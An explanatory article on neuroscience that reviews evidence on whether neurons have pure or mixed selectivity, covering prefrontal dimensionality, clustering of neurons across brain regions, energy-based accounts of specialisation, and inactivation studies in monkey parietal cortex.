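- In the recognition task, the monkey saw another sequence of objects. It had to release the bar if the sequence matched the first one, and otherwise hold on until a matching sequence appeared.
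- In the recall task, three objects appeared together, including the two from the start of the trial. The monkey had to look at those two in their original order.

The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks had 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions in total. Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons in the part of each trial before the test.

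Many of these neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C. A label could describe when such a neuron responds, but it would be hard to guess the neuron's function from that label. Tye and colleagues recall that the idea of neurons doing more than one thing was once so unwelcome that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

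### Information that averages hide

Researchers usually test whether a neuron is selective for the task by comparing its average response across all recognition trials with its average across all recall trials. The two invented neurons below show what this comparison can miss.

| Condition | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, object A | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition, object B | 2 | 2 |
| Recall, object A | 2 | 10 |
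| Recall, object B | 10 | 2 |

Both neurons have an average firing rate of 6 in each task, so a researcher looking for "task neurons" would discard them. Yet X and Y fire at the same rate as each other in every recognition condition and at different rates in every recall condition, so comparing their rates always identifies the task. X prefers object A in one task and object B in the other, and averaging over the objects hides this change.

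Rigotti and colleagues added noise to the responses of every recorded neuron so that its average over the 12 recognition conditions equalled its average over the 12 recall conditions, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a decoder to identify the task from the whole population and tested it on other trials.

With the original data, the decoder's accuracy peaked close to 100% for the task and for each of the two objects. After the manipulation, its accuracy for the task was at chance early in the trial but rose steadily as the monkey saw more objects. The team got similar results when they removed selectivity for the first or second object instead, and when they subtracted the whole linear part of each neuron's response.

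The rise during the trial makes sense for a linear readout. If every neuron has the same average activity in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of their activity. The sum therefore can't be above the threshold in every recognition condition and below it in every recall condition. It can still be on the correct side in all but one condition, if its value in that condition is extreme enough to balance the others. Before any object appears, there are only two conditions, and equalising the averages removes the difference between them. After one object there are eight conditions, and a readout could classify up to seven correctly. After two objects it could classify 23 out of 24 correctly, provided the neurons are diverse enough.

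Accuracy also improved with more neurons. To estimate how well a larger population would do, the team built populations of 1,000 neurons by resampling the recorded ones with the objects relabelled. For example, they treated a recorded neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D as a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C.

This experiment shows that a population can carry information about a variable that none of its neurons would seem to encode in the usual test. A list of what each neuron prefers on average can therefore leave out a variable that the population represents well. However, the experiment equalised average responses and didn't test preferred-stimulus labels directly.

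### Nearly 17 million groupings

Rigotti and colleagues then estimated the activity's shattering dimensionality from the number of groupings that a linear readout could make. During the second delay, the estimate grew as they added neurons and levelled off near the maximum of 24, at which a linear readout could make all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) groupings. They needed resampled neurons as well as recorded ones to reach that level.

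For comparison, the researchers simulated neurons with pure selectivity and as much noise as the real ones. The simulated neurons had a dimensionality below 8, which corresponds to fewer than 256 groupings of the conditions. Neurons with pure selectivity can spread the conditions over only seven independent directions: three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task.

A population with one specialised neuron for each of the 24 conditions would also reach the maximum dimensionality. The team ruled this out because most neurons were active in too many conditions to be that specialised, and the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality. The team also trained a simulated readout neuron to perform a new, made-up task using the recorded activity, to illustrate the flexibility that high dimensionality allows.

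The estimate reached its maximum, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the population could use in a more complex task. Tye and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks involve few variables, sometimes only one or two.

### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

The results so far show what a readout could do with the activity, but not whether the monkeys depended on it. Rigotti and colleagues looked for evidence of this dependence by comparing correct trials with error trials. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task for this comparison, so the analysis covers only the 12 recall conditions and the 121 neurons with enough error trials.

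The dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%, and the team found that changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons or in the proportion of active neurons couldn't explain the drop.

Forgetting the objects does not seem to explain the monkey's errors. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials as on correct trials it hadn't seen. The team checked that the accuracies didn't match only because the decoder was already performing as well as it could.

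The researchers then split each neuron's response into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality was still lower on error trials than on correct trials when they removed the linear part, but the difference was negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. So the nonlinear interactions weakened when the monkeys made mistakes, while the information about each object remained.

In the recall task, the monkey only has to look at the first object and then the second, so it isn't obvious why losing the interactions should matter if a decoder can still identify both. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that a circuit's neurons must produce the right activity at every moment up to and including the final response, and that each step is like another grouping that some neuron has to make. That is plausible, but the estimate counts all groupings equally, and the analysis doesn't identify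 which ones the monkeys needed.

### How far the evidence goes

The link between dimensionality and errors is a correlation. Nobody weakened the interactions to see whether the monkeys would make more mistakes. A lapse of attention, for example, could weaken the interactions and separately cause the error.

The team speculates that activity may vary more on error trials because of inputs unrelated to the task. They argue on theoretical grounds that neurons with strong interactions are more sensitive to such inputs than pure neurons are, which makes nonlinear mixing "most useful but also most fragile". If so, the drop in dimensionality might be an early sign of a disturbance that does its harm elsewhere.

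Another weakness is that the team pooled neurons from different sessions, which removes any noise the neurons share. They report that ignoring this shared noise had no appreciable effect on decoding accuracy. This supports the decoding results, but it is less direct evidence about the count of groupings, many of which are harder to read out.

Relabelling the objects to create resampled neurons also assumes that the brain contains other neurons that respond in the same ways to different objects. This seems reasonable for arbitrary objects, and the team checked that the procedure didn't create artificial dimensions. Still, the figure of 24 is an estimate for a larger population, not a measurement from the 237 neurons alone.

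Finally, the analysis assumes a linear readout. A real neuron's dendrites may combine inputs nonlinearly, and so could make groupings that a linear readout can't. Rigotti and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that if all the important nonlinear steps happened inside individual neurons, the firing rates could have stayed low-dimensional, and they didn't. This is a good argument that some of the mixing happens before the readout, but it doesn't show that downstream neurons use it as a linear readout would.

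### Where the mixing might come from

The diversity in these neurons might result from random wiring alone. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, tested this on the same recordings. They sorted the neurons by whether the task, the first object, the second object or any interaction between them had a significant effect. Then they built a model in which each prefrontal neuron received random connections from input cells that each represented one task or one object in one position.

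The random model only partly matched the data, so Lindsay and colleagues added a rewiring step. For each model neuron, they found the variable that best described its response and redirected some connections to strengthen the input from that variable. A single number, the probability of redirecting a connection, controlled the amount of rewiring. With the right value, the model accurately reproduced the pattern of selectivity in the recordings. Perhaps surprisingly, making each neuron's inputs more specialised increased mixed selectivity and reduced pure selectivity.

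They interpret the rewiring as a result of Hebbian learning in which connections compete. The fit shows that this kind of learning could explain the data, but the experiment didn't observe any connections changing. Johnston and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the wiring is purely random. A random network would need many more neurons than necessary to produce codes that mix nearly all the features of a stimulus.

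Lindsay and colleagues also predicted that, if learning shapes the mixing, the amount of rewiring needed to match the data should increase as an animal gets better at its task.

### A weaker result in other monkeys

Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, looked for mixing in two monkeys doing a different memory task. A white square appeared somewhere on a screen, followed three seconds later by a second square. The monkey had to keep looking at the centre if the second square was in the same place as the first, and look at the second square if it wasn't. They classified a neuron as nonlinear if its location preference depended on whether the square was the first or the second.

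By this test, 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) were nonlinear, compared with 29 of 654 neurons (4.4%) in the posterior parietal cortex, another area involved in working memory. Prefrontal neurons were more selective in general, but the difference between the areas remained significant when Dang and colleagues matched the samples for selectivity.

The test used a 5% significance level, so about 5% of neurons would pass it even if none had an interaction. The parietal figure is no higher than that. In the prefrontal cortex, chance would account for about 20 of the 35 neurons, so there seems to be some real mixing in that sample, but far less than in the 2013 study.

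Mixing increased within a session as the monkeys' performance improved. Each day, when the two squares didn't match, the second one always appeared at the same reference location, and the monkeys did better overall as they learned where that was. Over the same period, the average strength of the interaction, measured by an F-score, rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal neurons and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal neurons. Both increases were statistically significant. They fit the idea that mixing grows with learning, although anything else that changed steadily during the session could have contributed.

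Dang and colleagues did not replicate the link between errors and a loss of nonlinear information. The average F-score for the interaction in prefrontal neurons was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. They conclude that such a loss may not be the main cause of mistakes in their task, but they warn that mixing was rare to begin with and that they had fewer error trials. An F-score averages about 1 when there is no interaction, so there was hardly any interaction to weaken on error trials, and the result isn't strong evidence against the link.

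### Errors and learning in more recent work

The evidence for the link is stronger in mice. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice in a virtual maze had to turn towards the wall colour that matched a remembered one. The researchers imaged many cells at once, so this analysis didn't rely on pooled data. In the primary visual cortex, the retrosplenial cortex and one part of the posterior parietal cortex, groups of mixed cells carried more information about the correct direction before correct choices than before errors. Groups of pure cells showed no significant difference.

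The error trials are hard to interpret because, on a correct trial, the correct direction is also the direction the mouse is about to turn. A cell that reflected only the planned turn would signal the wrong direction on an error trial, and so appear to have lost information about the correct one. Information about direction appeared before the mice began to turn, but they could already have planned the turn by then. The researchers also imaged mice that ran through the maze without learning the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nonlinearity of the mixed cells was 0.27 in these mice and 0.54 in trained ones, with about 0.2 expected by chance.

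*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes dimensionality decreasing, rather than increasing, as two monkeys learned a task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape on a screen, and the exclusive-or of the two determined whether a reward followed. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons throughout learning, starting with the monkeys' first session.

At first, colour, shape and their exclusive-or could all be decoded, and the neurons' selectivity looked randomly mixed. As the monkeys learned to anticipate the reward, decoding of colour and shape got worse while decoding of the exclusive-or stayed about the same. Average dimensionality fell, and the share of variance along the direction with the most variance rose from 47% to 58%.

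This doesn't directly contradict the 2013 result, which compared good and bad trials in monkeys that already knew the task. The interaction that predicted the reward remained after learning, and the information that faded was mostly information the monkeys no longer needed separately. A neural population can therefore lose dimensions while an animal improves, as long as the population keeps the interactions the task requires. However, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so some of the late activity may reflect an expected reward more than a rule.

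The researchers suggest that training history could explain the difference between the studies. Their monkeys began the full task on the first day and had one rule to learn. Other experiments often build up a task in stages, or make the same information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others, which may lead the prefrontal cortex to retain more of the information. The monkeys in the 2013 study alternated between recognition and recall, so the high dimensionality of their prefrontal activity may partly reflect the need to switch. Recording the same animals before and after they learn a second task would be a good way to test this.

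## Are neurons specialised or mixed?

Rigotti and colleagues found highly mixed neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex, but other researchers have recorded neurons elsewhere that appear specialised. The argument is old and heated. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Lorenzo Posani, a neuroscientist who helped to organise a conference session on the question in 2023, recalled how vehement the discussion was.

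"Specialised" can mean two things. It can mean that a neuron responds to only one variable, which is pure selectivity, or that a population's neurons fall into distinct groups, which makes the population categorical. A population can have either property without the other. If fifty neurons respond to variables a and b as 10ab and another fifty as 5a + 5b, they form two tight groups, although every neuron mixes a and b. Neurons that respond only to the orientation of a bar are all pure, but they form no groups if their preferred orientations are spread evenly around the circle.

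### No groups in the rat parietal cortex

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, looked for specialised groups of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, an area involved in many kinds of behaviour. The rats saw a series of flashes, heard a series of clicks, or got both together, then went to one of two ports to report whether the events came at a high or a low rate. If the area contained specialised neurons, some might track the rat's choice while others tracked whether the evidence was visual or auditory.

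The team designed new tests for this experiment, including PAIRS, and found no evidence that the neurons fell into categories. Sensitivity to the choice and to the type of evidence, and the timing of the responses, were distributed across the neurons as if at random. A readout could still recover both the choice and the type of evidence by weighting the same neurons differently for each.

Raposo and colleagues also compared activity while a rat was deciding with activity while it was moving. The population varied along different directions in activity space during the two periods. They concluded that a single network supported both. Separate groups of neurons for deciding and moving could also produce this result, but the tests had found no groups.

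The published dataset covers five rats. The tests may have missed weakly separated groups, and the experiment varied only a few things, so the area could contain groups that differ in some other way. The results are still good evidence against clearly separate populations of "choice neurons" and "vision neurons" in this area.

### Groups in the orbitofrontal cortex

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), also at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, came to a very different conclusion about another part of the rat brain, the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in judging how good an option is. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* describes their recordings from rats that had to identify mixtures of odours, some much harder than others, for rewards of different sizes.

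The team first clustered the neurons by their responses alone and found distinct groups. They then fitted a simple model of the rats' choices and found that each group's response profile matched one of the model's quantities, such as decision confidence, which is how likely a choice is to be right. The order of these steps matters because a researcher who starts from a list of variables and assigns every neuron to the closest one will end up with groups whether or not the brain has any.

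Hirokawa and colleagues also found that orbitofrontal neurons that send their output to the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, carried a sustained signal of a single variable, integrated value. The label "value" is more credible than usual here because these neurons share a destination as well as a response, though the finding doesn't show what the striatum does with the signal.

Treating value as a single variable is also partly a choice. Suppose value is the probability of a reward multiplied by its size, and a neuron's firing rate is proportional to value. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and sizes of 1 and 2, the four values are 0.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.8. The interaction is 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.3, so a researcher who analysed probability and size separately would classify this neuron as nonlinear mixed. Whether neurons form groups depends less on such choices, because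 two neurons that respond alike in every condition do so however the conditions are described.

Other work on orbitofrontal cortex mostly supports the idea that neurons there fall into groups. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) sorted neurons once by their responses alone and once by the variable that best explained each neuron's activity, then measured how well the two sortings agreed. They concluded that the code was categorical in monkeys making economic choices.

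*Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* (Hocker, Brody and colleagues, 2021) analyses neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats that chose between two offers with signalled probabilities and volumes of reward. The researchers clustered the neurons by the time course of their responses, and separately by their average firing rates on different kinds of trial. Each method gave a small number of clusters, but only two clusters robustly contained the same neurons under both methods. Earlier studies had found more clusters. The orbitofrontal cortex probably has some group structure, but the number of groups seems to depend on how researchers look for them.

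Researchers disagree about how specialised neurons are. Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, told The Transmitter that his team had found a diverse population of neurons involved in a risky-choice task, where the usual account would predict a cluster of abstract value neurons. *Cognition and the single neuron* (Christensen, Ott and Kepecs, 2022), a review of work on the frontal cortex, describes the two main approaches to the region's complex responses as "successful yet seemingly incompatible".

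Some conclusions hold whether neurons are specialised or mixed. Livi, Zhang and colleagues had assigned each neuron in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex to a single variable, and found that different layers of the cortex represented different decision variables. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026), they repeated the analysis but allowed each neuron to encode several variables, and still found the layered organisation.

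### The same person in two stories

For a concept cell, such as the one that fired in response to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, an obvious test of specialisation is whether its response changes with context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, ran this test on patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe. The patients learned and later recalled two different stories about the same person or place. A neuron that encoded the person together with the events should respond differently in the two stories.

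Of the neurons that initially responded to the person or place, 97% showed no effect of the story while the patients were learning it, and none showed an effect during recall. Of the neurons that had not responded at first, fewer than 1% responded to a particular person or place in a particular story. A decoder using all the neurons together could identify the person or place but not which story it was in.

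The decoding result matters because a population can carry information that none of its neurons seems to encode, as in the prefrontal recordings. Here, the recorded population didn't seem to carry the information either. But the 97% applies to neurons that had already responded to a person or place, and such neurons were a minority in the 2005 study that found the Jennifer Aniston cell. Two stories about one person are also a fairly mild change of context, since the patient does the same thing with both.

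*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* describes an experiment in which the content was a picture and the context was a question about the pictures. Some neurons responded to particular pictures and others to the question, and the two populations were largely separate. The picture neurons' responses generalised across questions, and the question neurons' responses generalised across pictures. Only 50 neurons represented specific combinations of picture and question. After pictures had been paired with questions in the experiment, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. The brain may therefore combine content and context partly through links between specialised neurons, with little need for neurons that mix the two.

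A bigger change of context, such as a new task, can change what a neuron responds to. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) followed the same neurons while patients did a memory task and a navigation task. Many neurons kept the same kind of response, but others responded to stimuli in the memory task and to the position of items in a sequence in the navigation task. A label for one of those neurons could be accurate across stories but wrong when the patient switched tasks.

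### Forty-three regions, one task

These studies differ in species, brain area, task and clustering method all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Posani and colleagues avoided most of this problem by applying one method to many areas of the mouse cortex during one task. Their study appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, but the figures below come from the November 2024 preprint.

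The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience labs, and covered 13,733 neurons in 43 cortical regions. Mice turned a wheel to move an image from the side of a screen to the centre, and received water if they succeeded. The image appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so the mice could learn which side to expect.

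For each neuron, the team fitted a regression that predicted its activity from eight variables: the block, the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisking and licking. They summed each variable's effect over the trial, which gave eight numbers per neuron. They used the silhouette score to test whether the neurons in a region formed tighter groups than artificial neurons drawn from a single cloud.

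The test required at least 50 usable neurons per region, which left about 20 of the 43 regions. Only three of these passed after correction for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

Much of the team works at Columbia University, whose Zuckerman Institute described the study in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. According to that article, neurons in primary sensory areas behaved in specialised ways, while those elsewhere responded much more diversely. This is a fair summary of the overall trend, but it makes the sensory areas sound more specialised than they were, since five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex had enough neurons for the test and did not pass.

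Of the five groups in the visual cortex, two reflected the block, two reflected whisking, and one reflected a combination of side, contrast and choice. Most people wouldn't expect this of visual specialists either. But none of the eight variables describes the image's orientation or shape, so the result doesn't show whether these neurons prefer particular orientations, as Hubel and Wiesel's cells did.

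The clearer pattern was a gradual change across the cortex. Other researchers had ranked the regions from sensory to cognitive, using the direction of the connections between them. The table shows how several measures correlated with a region's rank. A positive number means the measure rose towards the cognitive end.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Strength of grouping, from the eight sensitivities | −0.63 |
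| Strength of grouping, from average responses to 16 conditions | −0.62 |
| Participation ratio for the 16 conditions | 0.75 |
| Number of conditions the region distinguishes | 0.74 |

The 16 conditions were all the combinations of side, contrast, block and whisking, each with two values. To count how many a region distinguished, the team trained a readout on every pair of conditions, merged any pair it couldn't tell apart, and repeated this until every remaining pair was distinguishable. The count ranged from 5 in the nose part of the somatosensory cortex to all 16 in the secondary motor cortex.

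Groups reappeared in some large modules of the cortex when the team pooled neurons from regions that had shown no significant groups of their own. The somatomotor module scored about 7 standard deviations above the artificial neurons and the medial module about 5. The prefrontal and lateral modules still showed no groups, but the cortex as a whole did. Posani compares this to a map of voters in which whole areas lean one way although every neighbourhood is mixed.

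So it makes some sense to describe a region by what its neurons tend to respond to, but much less sense to expect its neurons to come in types. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers on the study, says in The Transmitter, "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons."

The evidence has weaknesses. On average, the regression explained only 16% of the variance in neurons' activity, and noise in the eight numbers would blur the boundaries between any groups that exist. The team left out neurons that the regression predicted poorly, which helps but limits the result to neurons whose activity these variables can predict. Posani and colleagues consider the task the main limitation, because it was fairly simple and the mice had trained only on it, often for longer than they needed to.

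### Why k groups limit dimensionality to k

Posani and colleagues found that regions with stronger grouping had lower participation ratios, with a correlation of −0.75. The reason is easiest to see when the groups are perfect. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 belong to the same group, so they have the same response r in every condition. Then any readout that uses them computes

w₁·r + w₂·r = (w₁ + w₂)·r

Only the sum of the two weights matters, so each group acts as a single neuron, and k perfect groups allow at most k dimensions. If two groups have responses that are multiples of each other, there are fewer than k dimensions.

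Real groups are never perfect, and the differences within a group add directions. Posani and colleagues worked out how much. Let M be the number of conditions, k the number of groups, and σ the spread of neurons within a group relative to the spread of the group centres. If the groups sit at random positions, the participation ratio is about

PR = M·k·(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k·(1 + σ²)²)

For 16 conditions and four groups, the formula gives a participation ratio of 3.0 when the groups are perfect, 4.3 when σ is 0.5 and 7.8 when σ is 1. Diversity within groups can therefore raise dimensionality a lot without adding groups. When the team put each region's values into the formula, the predictions correlated with the measured participation ratios at 0.72, with a slope close to 1.

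They treat the formula as an upper limit, on the grounds that any extra structure would lower the dimensionality, but some arrangements exceed it. The small population with one neuron per condition has four groups and four conditions, for which the formula gives 1.8, but its participation ratio is 3. A brain area could in principle be both perfectly categorical and high-dimensional if it had a separate group for nearly every condition, but the number of groups needed would grow exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of conditions does.

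Weak groups of neurons also do little to limit a readout's flexibility. In nearly every region, including the three with significant groups, a linear readout could make about 90% or more of the balanced groupings of conditions that the team tried. This counts only the conditions that a region distinguishes, and the threshold was fairly low, since a grouping passed if the readout was right at least 65% of the time. Still, finding groups of neurons in a region isn't enough to conclude that a readout can do little with its activity.

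### The opposite trend in monkeys

In 2018, Brincat and colleagues reported that dimensionality fell from sensory to frontal cortex in monkeys, the reverse of the trend in the mice. The monkeys sorted coloured, moving patterns by either colour or direction of motion, depending on a cue. Activity in the visual areas MT and V4 closely followed the stimulus. The lateral prefrontal cortex mostly represented the current rule and the category of the colour or motion, which were what mattered for the task. Areas in between represented a mixture of both and had intermediate dimensionality.

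The choice of variables may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose an experiment uses four colours, and the monkey has to treat two as red and two as green. A sensory area that distinguishes all four can spread them over three dimensions. An area that encodes only the category puts them at two points, which span one dimension. In an experiment with a lot of sensory detail, sensory areas can be high-dimensional, and the prefrontal cortex then discards some of that detail.

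The mouse experiment gave the brain very little sensory detail to discard. Only two of its four variables described the image, so an area that encoded nothing else could distinguish at most four of the 16 conditions. An area that also encoded the block and the whisking could distinguish all 16. Across regions, the participation ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of conditions a region distinguished. Both experiments would fit the pattern that dimensionality is highest in the regions that distinguish the most conditions in that experiment. The mouse visual cortex isn't low-dimensional in general, since its responses to 2,800 natural images varied along hundreds of directions.

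The monkeys also had to switch between two rules, while each mouse had only one task. On the usual argument for mixed selectivity, switching should raise dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex, which makes the monkey result more surprising. Brincat and colleagues suggested that dimensionality in higher areas may depend on the task, which would allow either trend.

The effect of species is harder to judge, because nobody has given mice and monkeys the same task and recorded from matching areas. The choice of dimensionality estimator could matter too, since an area whose variance is concentrated in a few directions can still support nearly every grouping of the task conditions. A low participation ratio in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex would therefore not contradict the near-maximal shattering dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found there. Showing mice many different images during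 a decision task would directly test the explanation based on variables. If that explanation is right, the trend should flatten or reverse.

### When does it pay to specialise?

In 2022, Whittington and colleagues proposed that saving energy could explain why some brain areas have specialised neurons, even though mixed ones are so useful. They assumed that a linear readout must be able to recover each variable, that firing rates can't be negative, and that the brain keeps both its activity and its connection strengths as low as possible. They proved that when the variables are independent, each neuron represents only one variable in the solution that uses the least energy.

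A small example shows where the saving comes from. Two variables, a and b, are each −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A pure pair of neurons has responses a and b, while a mixed pair has responses (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A readout needs equally strong connections to recover a and b from either pair. But all four responses are sometimes negative, so each neuron needs a baseline that raises its lowest response to zero. This baseline is 1 for the pure neurons and √2 for the mixed neurons, because a and b can both lower a mixed neuron's response at the same time.

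If we measure energy as the average squared firing rate, summed over both neurons, the pure pair uses 4 units and the mixed pair uses 6. If firing rates could be negative, no neuron would need a baseline and both pairs would use 2. Mixing therefore takes more energy here because firing rates can't be negative.

Dorrell and colleagues showed in 2025 that the variables don't have to be independent. The range of combinations that occur matters, in particular whether the extreme values of one variable occur together with the extreme values of the other. Suppose a and b can now be −1, 0 or 1, but whenever one is at an extreme, the other is 0. The two variables then never push a mixed neuron down at the same time, so the mixed neurons need a smaller baseline than the pure ones.

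| Combinations of a and b that occur | Energy of the pure pair | Energy of the mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

The variables are uncorrelated in both rows, but the more efficient arrangement differs. Dorrell and colleagues used this idea to explain why some recordings from the entorhinal cortex found neurons that mixed an animal's position with reward, while others found the two kept apart. The idea also gives a reason for mixing that doesn't depend on flexible readouts. If they are right, whether a neuron gets a clean label depends partly on which combinations of events the animal has experienced, and an experimenter can change those combinations by accident when designing the task.

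These calculations leave out the energy that neurons use whatever they are doing. Posani and colleagues suggest that specialisation may save too little energy to matter compared with the brain's high baseline consumption, which could be why they found so few groups.

Some tasks may need groups for a different reason. In 2022, Dubreuil and colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which units feed back to one another, on several tasks from neuroscience. They measured the statistics of the trained connections, then built new networks with random connections drawn from the same statistics. When they drew every unit from a single distribution, so that there were no groups, the new networks could make simple perceptual decisions but failed at tasks in which the right response to the same input depends on the context. For those tasks, the networks needed units drawn from at least two distributions.

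The groups helped because a context signal could make one group more responsive and another less so, which changed the input that drove the decision. But these networks were restricted to low-dimensional dynamics, which matters because a population without such groups can also make a response depend on context if it has enough diverse nonlinear neurons, as the exclusive-or example showed.

Economic choice may be another case where groups emerge readily. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports that 20 separately trained networks all developed the same functional cell types, which encoded the value of an offer, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. Researchers have reported similar variables in the primate orbitofrontal cortex. If the networks are a good guide, this area may contain groups because of what it computes, while the parietal cortex of a rat counting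 flashes may not need them.

Recordings from animals performing several demanding tasks might therefore reveal more groups than the mouse data did, a possibility Posani and colleagues raise but leave to future studies. A recent study of the prefrontal cortex seems consistent with this possibility. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) reports that researchers found clusters of neurons that performed the same computation in different tasks, even though the information they stored could be a sensory input in one task and a planned action in another. Such neurons would be specialised in a sense, but measuring their preferred stimulus in any one task would not reveal the computation they share.

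## Does a unit's selectivity predict what happens when the unit is removed?

The most direct way to test whether an animal depends on certain neurons is to silence them and see what gets worse. In AI models, researchers call this ablation.

A unit's selectivity could easily fail to predict the effect of removing it. Silencing a unit with response r and weight w removes w·r from a linear readout's sum, but selectivity describes only how r varies across conditions and gives no information about w.

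### Silencing two areas of the monkey brain

Monkeys can learn to watch a moving pattern and report its direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in area MT respond to the motion itself. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing as evidence for one target builds up, as we would expect of neurons that help make the decision.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area in turn. They used choice probability to measure how closely a neuron's firing followed the decision. They sorted trials with identical stimuli by the monkey's choice and calculated how often a spike count from one group would exceed a count from the other. A value of 0.5 means the firing is unrelated to the choice,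 and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly.

They silenced the neurons with the drug muscimol, which they estimated would act up to about 2.5 mm from the injection. Using electrodes next to the needle, they confirmed that the neurons there had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

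The monkeys could apparently do without LIP, even though its activity followed their decisions more closely than MT's did. When the team moved the pattern to a part of the screen that the silenced MT neurons didn't cover, performance recovered, so the drug hadn't just made the monkeys drowsy. The drug also had an effect in LIP. In a separate task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate.

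Other areas might have compensated for the loss of LIP, though. Katz and colleagues checked for this and found no change in performance within or across sessions. In six further sessions they put both targets on the same side, so that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to compensate, and still saw no clear effect. They accepted that LIP might contribute to decisions alongside other areas that can perform the same function.

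*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility in four monkeys by silencing about 1.5 times as much cortex and tracking their choices through each session. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. This bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. Averaging over whole sessions could easily miss such an effect.

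This is good evidence that LIP plays some part in such decisions, but it doesn't make choice probability a reliable guide to importance. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at seeing the motion, while silencing LIP mainly biased them against one side and had inconsistent effects on sensitivity. LIP's role probably also depends on the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys sorted directions of motion into arbitrary categories. Silencing LIP there showed that LIP helps evaluate the stimulus.

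### A chip with tuning curves

Nobody knows for certain what an LIP neuron does, so it's hard to tell how well its tuning curve describes its function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games.

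Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. But none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of a game. If one stage has a dark screen and does a lot of addition, while the next has a bright screen and does very little, transistors that help to add numbers will seem tuned to dark pixels.

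Next, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. For 1,565 of the transistors, all three games still started. For another 1,560, none did, and for the other 385, only one or two did. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* would be a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. For example, if *Donkey Kong* is the only game that carries a digit while it starts up, a transistor in the carry circuit will look specific to *Donkey Kong*. The game does need that transistor, but this doesn't tell us what the transistor does, and testing other games could give a different list of transistors that seem specific to one game.

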